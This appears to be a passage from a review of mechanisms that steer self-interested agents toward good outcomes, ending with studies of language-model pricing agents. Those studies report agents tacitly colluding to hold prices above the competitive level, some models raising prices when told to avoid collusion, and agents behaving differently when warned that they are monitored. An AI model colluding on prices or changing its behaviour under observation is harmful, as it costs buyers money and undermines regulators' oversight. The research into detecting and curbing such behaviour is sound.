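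The selfishness level is the gain to a player who is tempted to leave the best outcome, divided by the group's loss. In a version of Pigou's example with ten drivers, the wide road takes 10 minutes and the narrow road takes 1 minute for each driver on it. Total travel time is lowest, at 75 minutes, with five drivers on each road. A driver who moves from the wide road to the narrow one cuts their own time from 10 minutes to 6 but raises the total to 76. The driver gains 4 minutes and the group loses 1, so the selfishness level is 4 and the required w is 0.8. With a hundred drivers and a wide road that takes 100 minutes, the required w is 0.98.

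| Game | Selfishness level | Required w |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cinema or ballet | 0 | 0 |
| Public goods, 4 players | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Public goods, 40 players | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pigou's roads, 10 drivers | 4 | 0.8 |
| Firms that choose quantities | infinite | 1 |

In the public goods game, each player decides how much to pay into a common fund, and an authority doubles the fund and divides it equally. A contribution of 1 returns 0.5 to its giver in a group of four but only 0.05 in a group of forty, so larger groups need more altruism.

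Firms can come close to the joint optimum even when the level is infinite. When two firms hold output at the monopoly level, one of them can gain about 2.2 in profit by producing a tenth of a unit more, while their joint profit falls by only 0.01. As the increase shrinks, the ratio of this gain to the joint loss grows without limit, so no finite share of the total stabilises the exact optimum. But at w = 0.9, the firms in the earlier quantity market would together produce about 46.2 units, close to the monopoly's 45.

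A game can have a low selfishness level and a high price of anarchy. The game with three drivers and six roads has a selfishness level of 0, because the short routes are already an equilibrium for selfish drivers. Full altruism keeps that equilibrium but adds another with three times the total travel time. A designer who relies on the selfishness level may therefore still need a way to lead learners to the better equilibrium.

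### Payments that adapt to the learners

Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, study a mediator that leads learning agents to a chosen outcome by adding payments of zero or more to their rewards. The mediator adjusts the payments as the agents learn, while the agents keep their own objectives and learning rules.

One of their examples is a stag hunt, in which two hunters earn 5 each and two gatherers earn 2 each. If only one player hunts, it earns 0 and the gatherer earns 4. Hunting is better only if the other player hunts with probability above two thirds, so learners that start below this level typically end up gathering.

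If the other player hunts with probability p, a payment slightly above 2 − 3p makes hunting more attractive. The mediator has to offer a little over 1.4 when p is 0.2, a little over 0.5 when p is 0.5, and nothing once p exceeds two thirds. Both players then continue to hunt without payment and earn 5 each instead of 2, so the mediator bears the only cost, which is temporary.

A road toll cannot end in this way. In Pigou's example, the even split is not an equilibrium for selfish drivers, so they return to the narrow road as soon as the toll is removed. Temporary payments are enough only if the desired outcome is stable without them once the agents have reached it.

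The mediator may not know how the agents learn, and it can't restart them if a payment scheme fails. Huang and colleagues assume it has a list of possible learning rules that includes the true one. The mediator trains on simulations of every rule on the list before it interacts with the real agents. Its objective rewards a good final outcome and subtracts the total payments. The resulting strategy uses the agents' whole history, so the mediator can infer which rule they follow and adapt the payments. If the list is long, the mediator first explores to identify the rule, then concentrates on steering the agents.

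Huang and colleagues prove that, if some strategy works for every learning rule on the list, a large enough weight on the outcome brings the agents close to the goal. The proof assumes that the mediator knows the game, that the list includes the true learning rule, and that the agents' learning depends only on their current behaviour and rewards, not on their earlier history. Huang and colleagues also describe a 2023 method for a different class of agents, those that minimise regret. Under that method, the agents' average behaviour approaches the chosen equilibrium while the average payment per round approaches zero.

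### A tax-setter rewarded for equality and productivity

The AI Economist divides roles similarly in a simulated economy. Competing workers pursue their own payoffs, while a learning program sets their taxes and is rewarded for equality multiplied by productivity. Only the tax-setting program has the fairness index in its objective.

The tax-setter's objective depends on how it measures equality. Suppose productivity is total income, and equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, rescaled so that it is 0 when one worker has everything. Productivity times equality is then a weighted sum of incomes. With four workers, the weights from poorest to richest are 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0.

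| Incomes | Total | Equality | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10, 20, 30, 40 | 100 | 0.67 | 66.7 |
| 10, 20, 30, 30 | 90 | 0.74 | 66.7 |

The richest worker loses a quarter of its income, nobody gains, and the tax-setter's reward stays the same. With two workers, the product of equality and output is twice the lower income. An objective that appears to balance the two can therefore give no weight to the top earner's income, except as a source of money for others. It also includes income but not effort, so a tax that makes poorer workers work much longer for slightly more money would raise the reward.

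### A mediator that chooses who leads

Dodwadmath and Maghsudi's mediator influences agents mainly by deciding who gets the valuable role of leader in each round. It chooses leaders to maximise the return of the worst-off agent over the whole episode. It records what each agent has earned, and a leader that takes too much may not lead again soon, so selfish agents have a reason to act fairly when they lead.

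They tested this on episodes of four rounds. In their prisoner's dilemma, a cooperating leader earns 2 and its follower 1, while a defecting leader earns 3 and its follower loses 2. In their version of chicken, a leader that drives straight on earns 7 and its follower 2, but both earn 6 if the leader brakes. These payoffs imply the following totals for two players:

| Leadership | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
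| --- | --- | --- |
| Same selfish leader throughout | 12 and −8 | 28 and 8 |
| Selfish leaders alternate | 2 and 2 | 18 and 18 |
| Fair leaders, best outcome for the worst-off | 6 and 6 | 24 and 24 |

The threat of losing the lead does not deter a leader in the last round. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi therefore let the mediator transfer rewards between agents at the end, but only if the last leader has behaved unfairly. Without this transfer, some leaders defected at the end. In five training runs per game, the mediator reached the best possible minimum in chicken and came close to it in the prisoner's dilemma, with both two and four players. It did better than alternation or a vote among the agents, which often failed to produce agreement.

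The method assumes that leading is an advantage and that followers respond to each leader in a simple, predictable way. It also needs an authority that every agent accepts. In the game of chicken, a player that leads every round without the mediator earns 28, but would earn 24 with it, so that player would have to be compelled or compensated to take part.

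## Language-model agents that set prices

A firm can also let a language model set its prices. In each round, the firm's software sends the model a prompt with past prices, sales and profits, and the model replies with a new price. The model doesn't learn from a reward while it competes. Its objective is a sentence in the prompt, such as an instruction to maximise long-run profit, and its earlier training determines how it responds to that sentence.

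A designer can change the objective by rewriting this instruction, called the prompt. The more expensive alternative is fine-tuning, which changes the model itself by training it further on new examples or rewards.

### What an instruction changes

Two prompts with the same stated objective can lead to different prices. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, gave each pair of agents one of two prompts, both with the instruction to maximise long-run profit. The first prompt also included an instruction not to undermine profitability, and the second included a statement that a lower price usually sells more. With a unit cost of 1, the average price was 1.73 under the first prompt and 1.40 under the second.

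Replacing the objective altogether has less predictable effects. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested several instructions on two copies of a small DeepSeek model that competed with each other:

| Instruction to both agents | Average price | Units sold per firm | Profit per firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximise profit | 1.67 | 43.5 | 27.4 |
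| Minimise the market price | 1.32 | 48.2 | 15.0 |
| Minimise profit | 1.28 | 43.9 | 1.8 |
| Maximise demand | 1.84 | 35.9 | 22.7 |

Agents told to maximise demand sold less than agents told to maximise profit, even though they could have set the price at zero. The instruction to minimise the price is the closest to a welfare objective, because total surplus in this market rises as the price falls towards cost. That instruction reduced the firms' profit by 45%, but the price stayed well above cost.

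The paper suggests that the model is reluctant to give up profit even when its instructions call for it. In a further test that supports this, the prompt used letters instead of words such as "price" and "profit". Agents told to minimise the price then charged 0.99, slightly below cost, but agents told to maximise profit charged 2.83 and earned only 7.2 each. The model's associations with these words seem to help it set sensible prices but interfere with other goals. Reluctance to lose profit can't be the whole explanation, because the agents that failed to maximise demand also earned less than the profit maximisers.

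### Fine-tuning on solved games

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fine-tuned two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They wanted one version to maximise its own payoff and the other to follow *homo moralis*, a model of moral behaviour by the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull. If π(x, y) is a player's expected payoff from strategy x when the other player uses strategy y, homo moralis maximises

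(1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x).

The second term is what the player would earn if the other player chose the same action. Lu and colleagues set κ, the weight on this term, to 0.5.

Suppose two cooperators earn 65 each, two defectors earn 25 each, and a lone defector earns 90 while the cooperator earns 10. Against a defector, cooperating scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 65 = 37.5 and defecting scores 25. Homo moralis therefore cooperates, although this lowers its payoff from 25 to 10.

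Homo moralis doesn't value equality for its own sake, because the other player's payoff does not appear in the formula. Lu and colleagues trained their models on a sequential dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move and each player is equally likely to have either role. Suppose two cooperators now earn only 45 each. If everyone exploits the other player in one role and accepts being exploited in the other, each player averages (90 + 10)/2 = 50. This is more than 45, so the second term favours a rule that produces a very unequal result in every game.

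The training data for each version consisted of 400 solved dilemmas. Each example listed the payoffs, worked through a calculation and gave the best strategy, assuming that the opponent cooperates as often as people did in an earlier experiment. Fine-tuning trained the model to reproduce these texts and never rewarded it for a high payoff or a high value of the formula, so the model could learn patterns that fit the examples but not the objective.

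Lu and colleagues also tried describing the two characters in the prompt. The table compares both methods with the original GPT-4o and o3-mini, an OpenAI model specialised in reasoning. The first two columns are averages over six sequential dilemmas. The last column comes from an ultimatum game in which the responder gets 15 if it accepts the offer and 10 if it refuses.

| Model | Cooperates when moving first | Cooperates after the other has cooperated | Accepts 15 instead of 10 |
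| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 98% | 54% |
| GPT-4o, prompt describes a self-interested agent | 66% | 100% | 74% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned to be self-interested | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, prompt describes a moral agent | 99% | 99% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned to be moral | 98% | 89% | 2% |
| o3-mini | 1% | 1% | 100% |

A self-interested player should always defect once the other has cooperated. Fine-tuning produced this behavior every time, which the prompt never did. But the fine-tuned self-interested version always cooperated when it moved first, even when its own stated beliefs made this a bad choice. In one dilemma, those beliefs implied an average payoff of 27.5 for cooperating and 50.3 for defecting. Lu and colleagues suspect that their training data contained too many games in which cooperating first was the right answer.

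Both fine-tuned versions failed the ultimatum game, which was not part of their training. The self-interested version always refused 15 and took 10 instead, and the moral version nearly always did, although accepting was better under both objectives. o3-mini accepted every time without fine-tuning.

A test about self-driving cars also gave mixed results. Lu and colleagues asked the models how willing they would be, from 0 to 100, to buy a car that sacrifices its passengers to save 20 pedestrians. The self-interested version answered 87.5 on average if it would be travelling with a coworker, but only 20 with a family member, a drop that Lu and colleagues take as a sign of self-interest. The moral version answered about 66 in both cases. However, a self-interested buyer should prefer a car that always protects its passengers, and the self-interested version was even less willing to buy that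 car, at 1 with a coworker and 0 with a family member.

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi fine-tuned a language model using a moral reward, as they had with simple learners, rather than solved examples. Some of the moral strategies the model learned in one dilemma carried over to other games.

### Two fine-tuned sellers

Lu and colleagues then had pairs of agents sell similar but not identical products. Each unit costs 1 to make, and firm 1 sells

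100 × e^(8 − 4p₁) / (1 + e^(8 − 4p₁) + e^(8 − 4p₂))

units per round, where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. If both firms maximise their own profit in a single round, each charges 1.473. Joint profit is highest at 1.925, the monopoly price.

The agents played three runs of 300 rounds in each condition. They saw up to 100 past rounds and kept notes on their plans. One prompt ("profit" in the table below) emphasised protecting long-run profit, and the other ("competition") encouraged exploration and mentioned that undercutting the rival increases sales. The table gives average prices over the last 20 rounds. Lu and colleagues show profits only in charts, so the other columns are calculated as if both firms always charged the average price.

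| Both agents | Prompt | Average price | Profit of each | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Profit | 1.838 | 33.2 | 39.3 | 105.8 |
| Self-interested | Profit | 1.726 | 31.1 | 48.6 | 110.8 |
| Moral | Profit | 1.639 | 28.6 | 56.2 | 113.4 |
| GPT-4o | Competition | 1.528 | 24.5 | 66.4 | 115.4 |
| Self-interested | Competition | 1.475 | 22.4 | 71.3 | 116.1 |
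| Moral | Competition | 1.436 | 20.7 | 75.0 | 116.4 |
| *Competitive equilibrium* | – | 1.473 | 22.3 | 71.5 | 116.1 |
| *Monopoly* | – | 1.925 | 33.7 | 32.7 | 100.2 |

The moral agents charged the lowest price under both prompts. Under the competition prompt, they priced below the competitive equilibrium, earning about 7% less than the equilibrium profit and 16% less than the original GPT-4o. Under the profit prompt, they earned 14% less than GPT-4o. Buyers gained more than the two firms lost under both prompts. They gained about 9 while the firms lost 8 under the competition prompt, and gained 17 while the firms lost 9 under the profit prompt.

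The charts label 44.6 as each agent's profit in the competitive equilibrium and 67.5 as each agent's profit under monopoly. By the paper's formulas, these are the two firms' combined profits, so readers who compare a single agent's profit with them will think the agent earned far too little.

The homo moralis formula favours higher prices than the moral agents charged, although Lu and colleagues consider those low prices consistent with homo moralis, which favours actions that everyone could take. If both firms charge the same price, each earns more as that price rises towards 1.925, so the formula's second term is largest at the monopoly price. With κ at 0.5, two firms that follow the formula in a single round would each charge about 1.71. At 1.436, a slightly higher price would raise both terms. Buyers benefited because the moral agents did not maximise the utility function behind their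 training. Agents that followed it more closely would raise prices, much as firms do when they maximise joint profit.

It is unclear why the moral agents charged so little. They tended to settle on a price and then hardly change it, so with only three runs the average depends heavily on where each run happened to settle. The prompt mattered more than the fine-tuning. Switching between the two prompts changed the average price by 0.20 to 0.31, while replacing GPT-4o with the moral version changed it by 0.09 to 0.20. A firm with a moral agent can therefore still end up charging high prices because of the prompt it chooses, whether or not it intends to.

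Lu and colleagues also paired a moral agent with a self-interested one. Under the profit prompt, the moral agent charged 1.683 and its rival 1.656, which implies profits of about 28.5 and 30.5. Two self-interested agents would earn 31.1 each, so if only one firm switched to the moral agent, it would lose about 8% of its profit. Under the competition prompt, the switch would barely change its profit. With so few runs, differences of this size could be due to chance.

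### Instructions not to collude

A designer can also keep the agents' profit objective and add a rule or a warning. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* and Garra tested this in the same market as Lu and colleagues, so prices can be compared across the three studies.

| Model | Addition to the prompt | Average price before | Average price after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
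| Small DeepSeek model | Avoid collusion | 1.669 | 1.900 |
| Small DeepSeek model | Avoid collusion, with a definition of a cartel | 1.669 | 2.068 |
| Small DeepSeek model | The government monitors your behaviour and thoughts | 1.669 | 1.566 |
| GPT-5.4 | Avoid collusion | 1.554 | 1.474 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, profit prompt | The market is monitored | 1.730 | 1.582 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, competition prompt | The market is monitored | 1.398 | 1.453 |

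The instruction to avoid collusion brought GPT-5.4 almost exactly to the competitive price, but it led the small DeepSeek model to raise its price nearly to the monopoly level. Adding the definition of a cartel pushed the small model's price above that level. Its profit fell from 27.4 to 24.4 with the instruction alone and to 22.4 with the definition. Both firms and buyers were worse off, so the fall in profit alone would wrongly suggest that the instruction had reduced collusion. The paper's explanation is that the extra text made the small model less rational, and the result with GPT-5.4 supports this.

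The warnings about monitoring had more consistent effects, lowering prices by 0.10 to 0.15 where they had been high, though not to the competitive level. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reports that GPT-5-mini responds to instructions to avoid collusion. Whether such instructions work may thus depend largely on how capable the model is.

For GPT-5.4, the instruction cost each firm about 9% of its profit when both firms received it. A firm that followed it alone, cutting its price to 1.474 while its rival stayed at 1.554, would earn almost the same as before because the extra sales would make up for the lower margin. The rival would lose about 15% of its profit. The greater risk for the compliant firm is that the rival also cuts its price.

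### Changing what the agents earn

Garra compared the warning with two changes to the market. In the first, a rule deducts expected damages from each firm's profit. These damages equal the firm's accumulated overcharges multiplied by the probability of detection, which rises with the average market price. The agents receive their reduced profits but not the rule. In the second, a third seller enters and charges a random price close to 1.47.

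| Change | Average price, profit prompt | Runs above the competitive price, profit prompt | Average price, competition prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.730 | 7 of 7 | 1.398 |
| Warning | 1.582 | 6 of 7 | 1.453 |
| Expected damages | 1.508 | 3 of 7 | 1.432 |
| Random third seller | 1.325 | 0 of 7 | 1.290 |

Under the profit prompt, expected damages worked better than the warning, and the third seller had the largest effect. Garra calls these results exploratory because they come from only one model and seven runs per condition.

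The damages rule changes the agents' behaviour without changing their objective. If both firms charged the average price in every round, the rule would reduce each firm's profit from about 31 to 24 before damages. Damages reduced profit by about another 5% in the last 50 rounds, which leaves each firm close to the competitive profit of 22.3. Buyers would gain about 20 per round.

Fines worked less well when a language model set them. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, a third copy of the small DeepSeek model acted as a warden, told to keep prices low while fining the firms as little as possible. The average price fell only from 1.669 to 1.641. The fines were typically a few per cent of profit, about as large as Garra's damages, so their size probably doesn't explain the difference. Garra's damages followed a fixed rule and grew while overcharging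 continued, which may have helped the agents learn that lower prices were more profitable. The pricing models also differed, and a larger one might have responded better to the warden.

The third seller lowered prices partly because it took customers from the other two. With a random seller in the market, even the competitive price falls from 1.47 to about 1.38. The agents priced below that level too, and Garra points out that such low prices aren't necessarily a good target for a regulator.

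Adding another language model can raise prices instead. Keppo and colleagues found that prices were 22% above the competitive level with two patient DeepSeek-R1 agents, 36% above it with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. A third agent that aims for long-run profit can help the others keep prices high, whereas Garra's random seller does not react to the other sellers.

Keppo and colleagues also changed the objective of just one agent, by telling it to focus on short-run profit. When it competed with a patient agent, prices were 10% above the competitive level instead of 22%. When both agents were short-sighted, prices were roughly competitive. Changing one agent's objective thus removed about half of the excess over the competitive price, although that agent was still maximising profit, only over a shorter period.

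### How the firm uses the model

The way a firm connects the model to the market also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied sellers of identical products, where customers buy from the cheapest and the competitive price is close to cost. In one setup, the agents saw the full history of both firms' prices and chose a new price every round, and they often kept prices well above cost. In another, they saw a summary of past results and assigned probabilities to different prices, which the software used to draw prices for the next 25 rounds. When two such agents competed, prices moved towards the competitive level, even though nobody had instructed them to avoid collusion.

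Bichler and colleagues suggest that raw price histories make it easy for agents to establish and maintain a high price. An agent given summaries sees a failed attempt at a high price only as a bad result, and shifts towards lower prices. Lu and colleagues, Garra and the tests on the small DeepSeek model all used something close to raw histories. A firm that used summaries might find that its agents need no warning, or that a moral version of an agent charges no less than an ordinary one.
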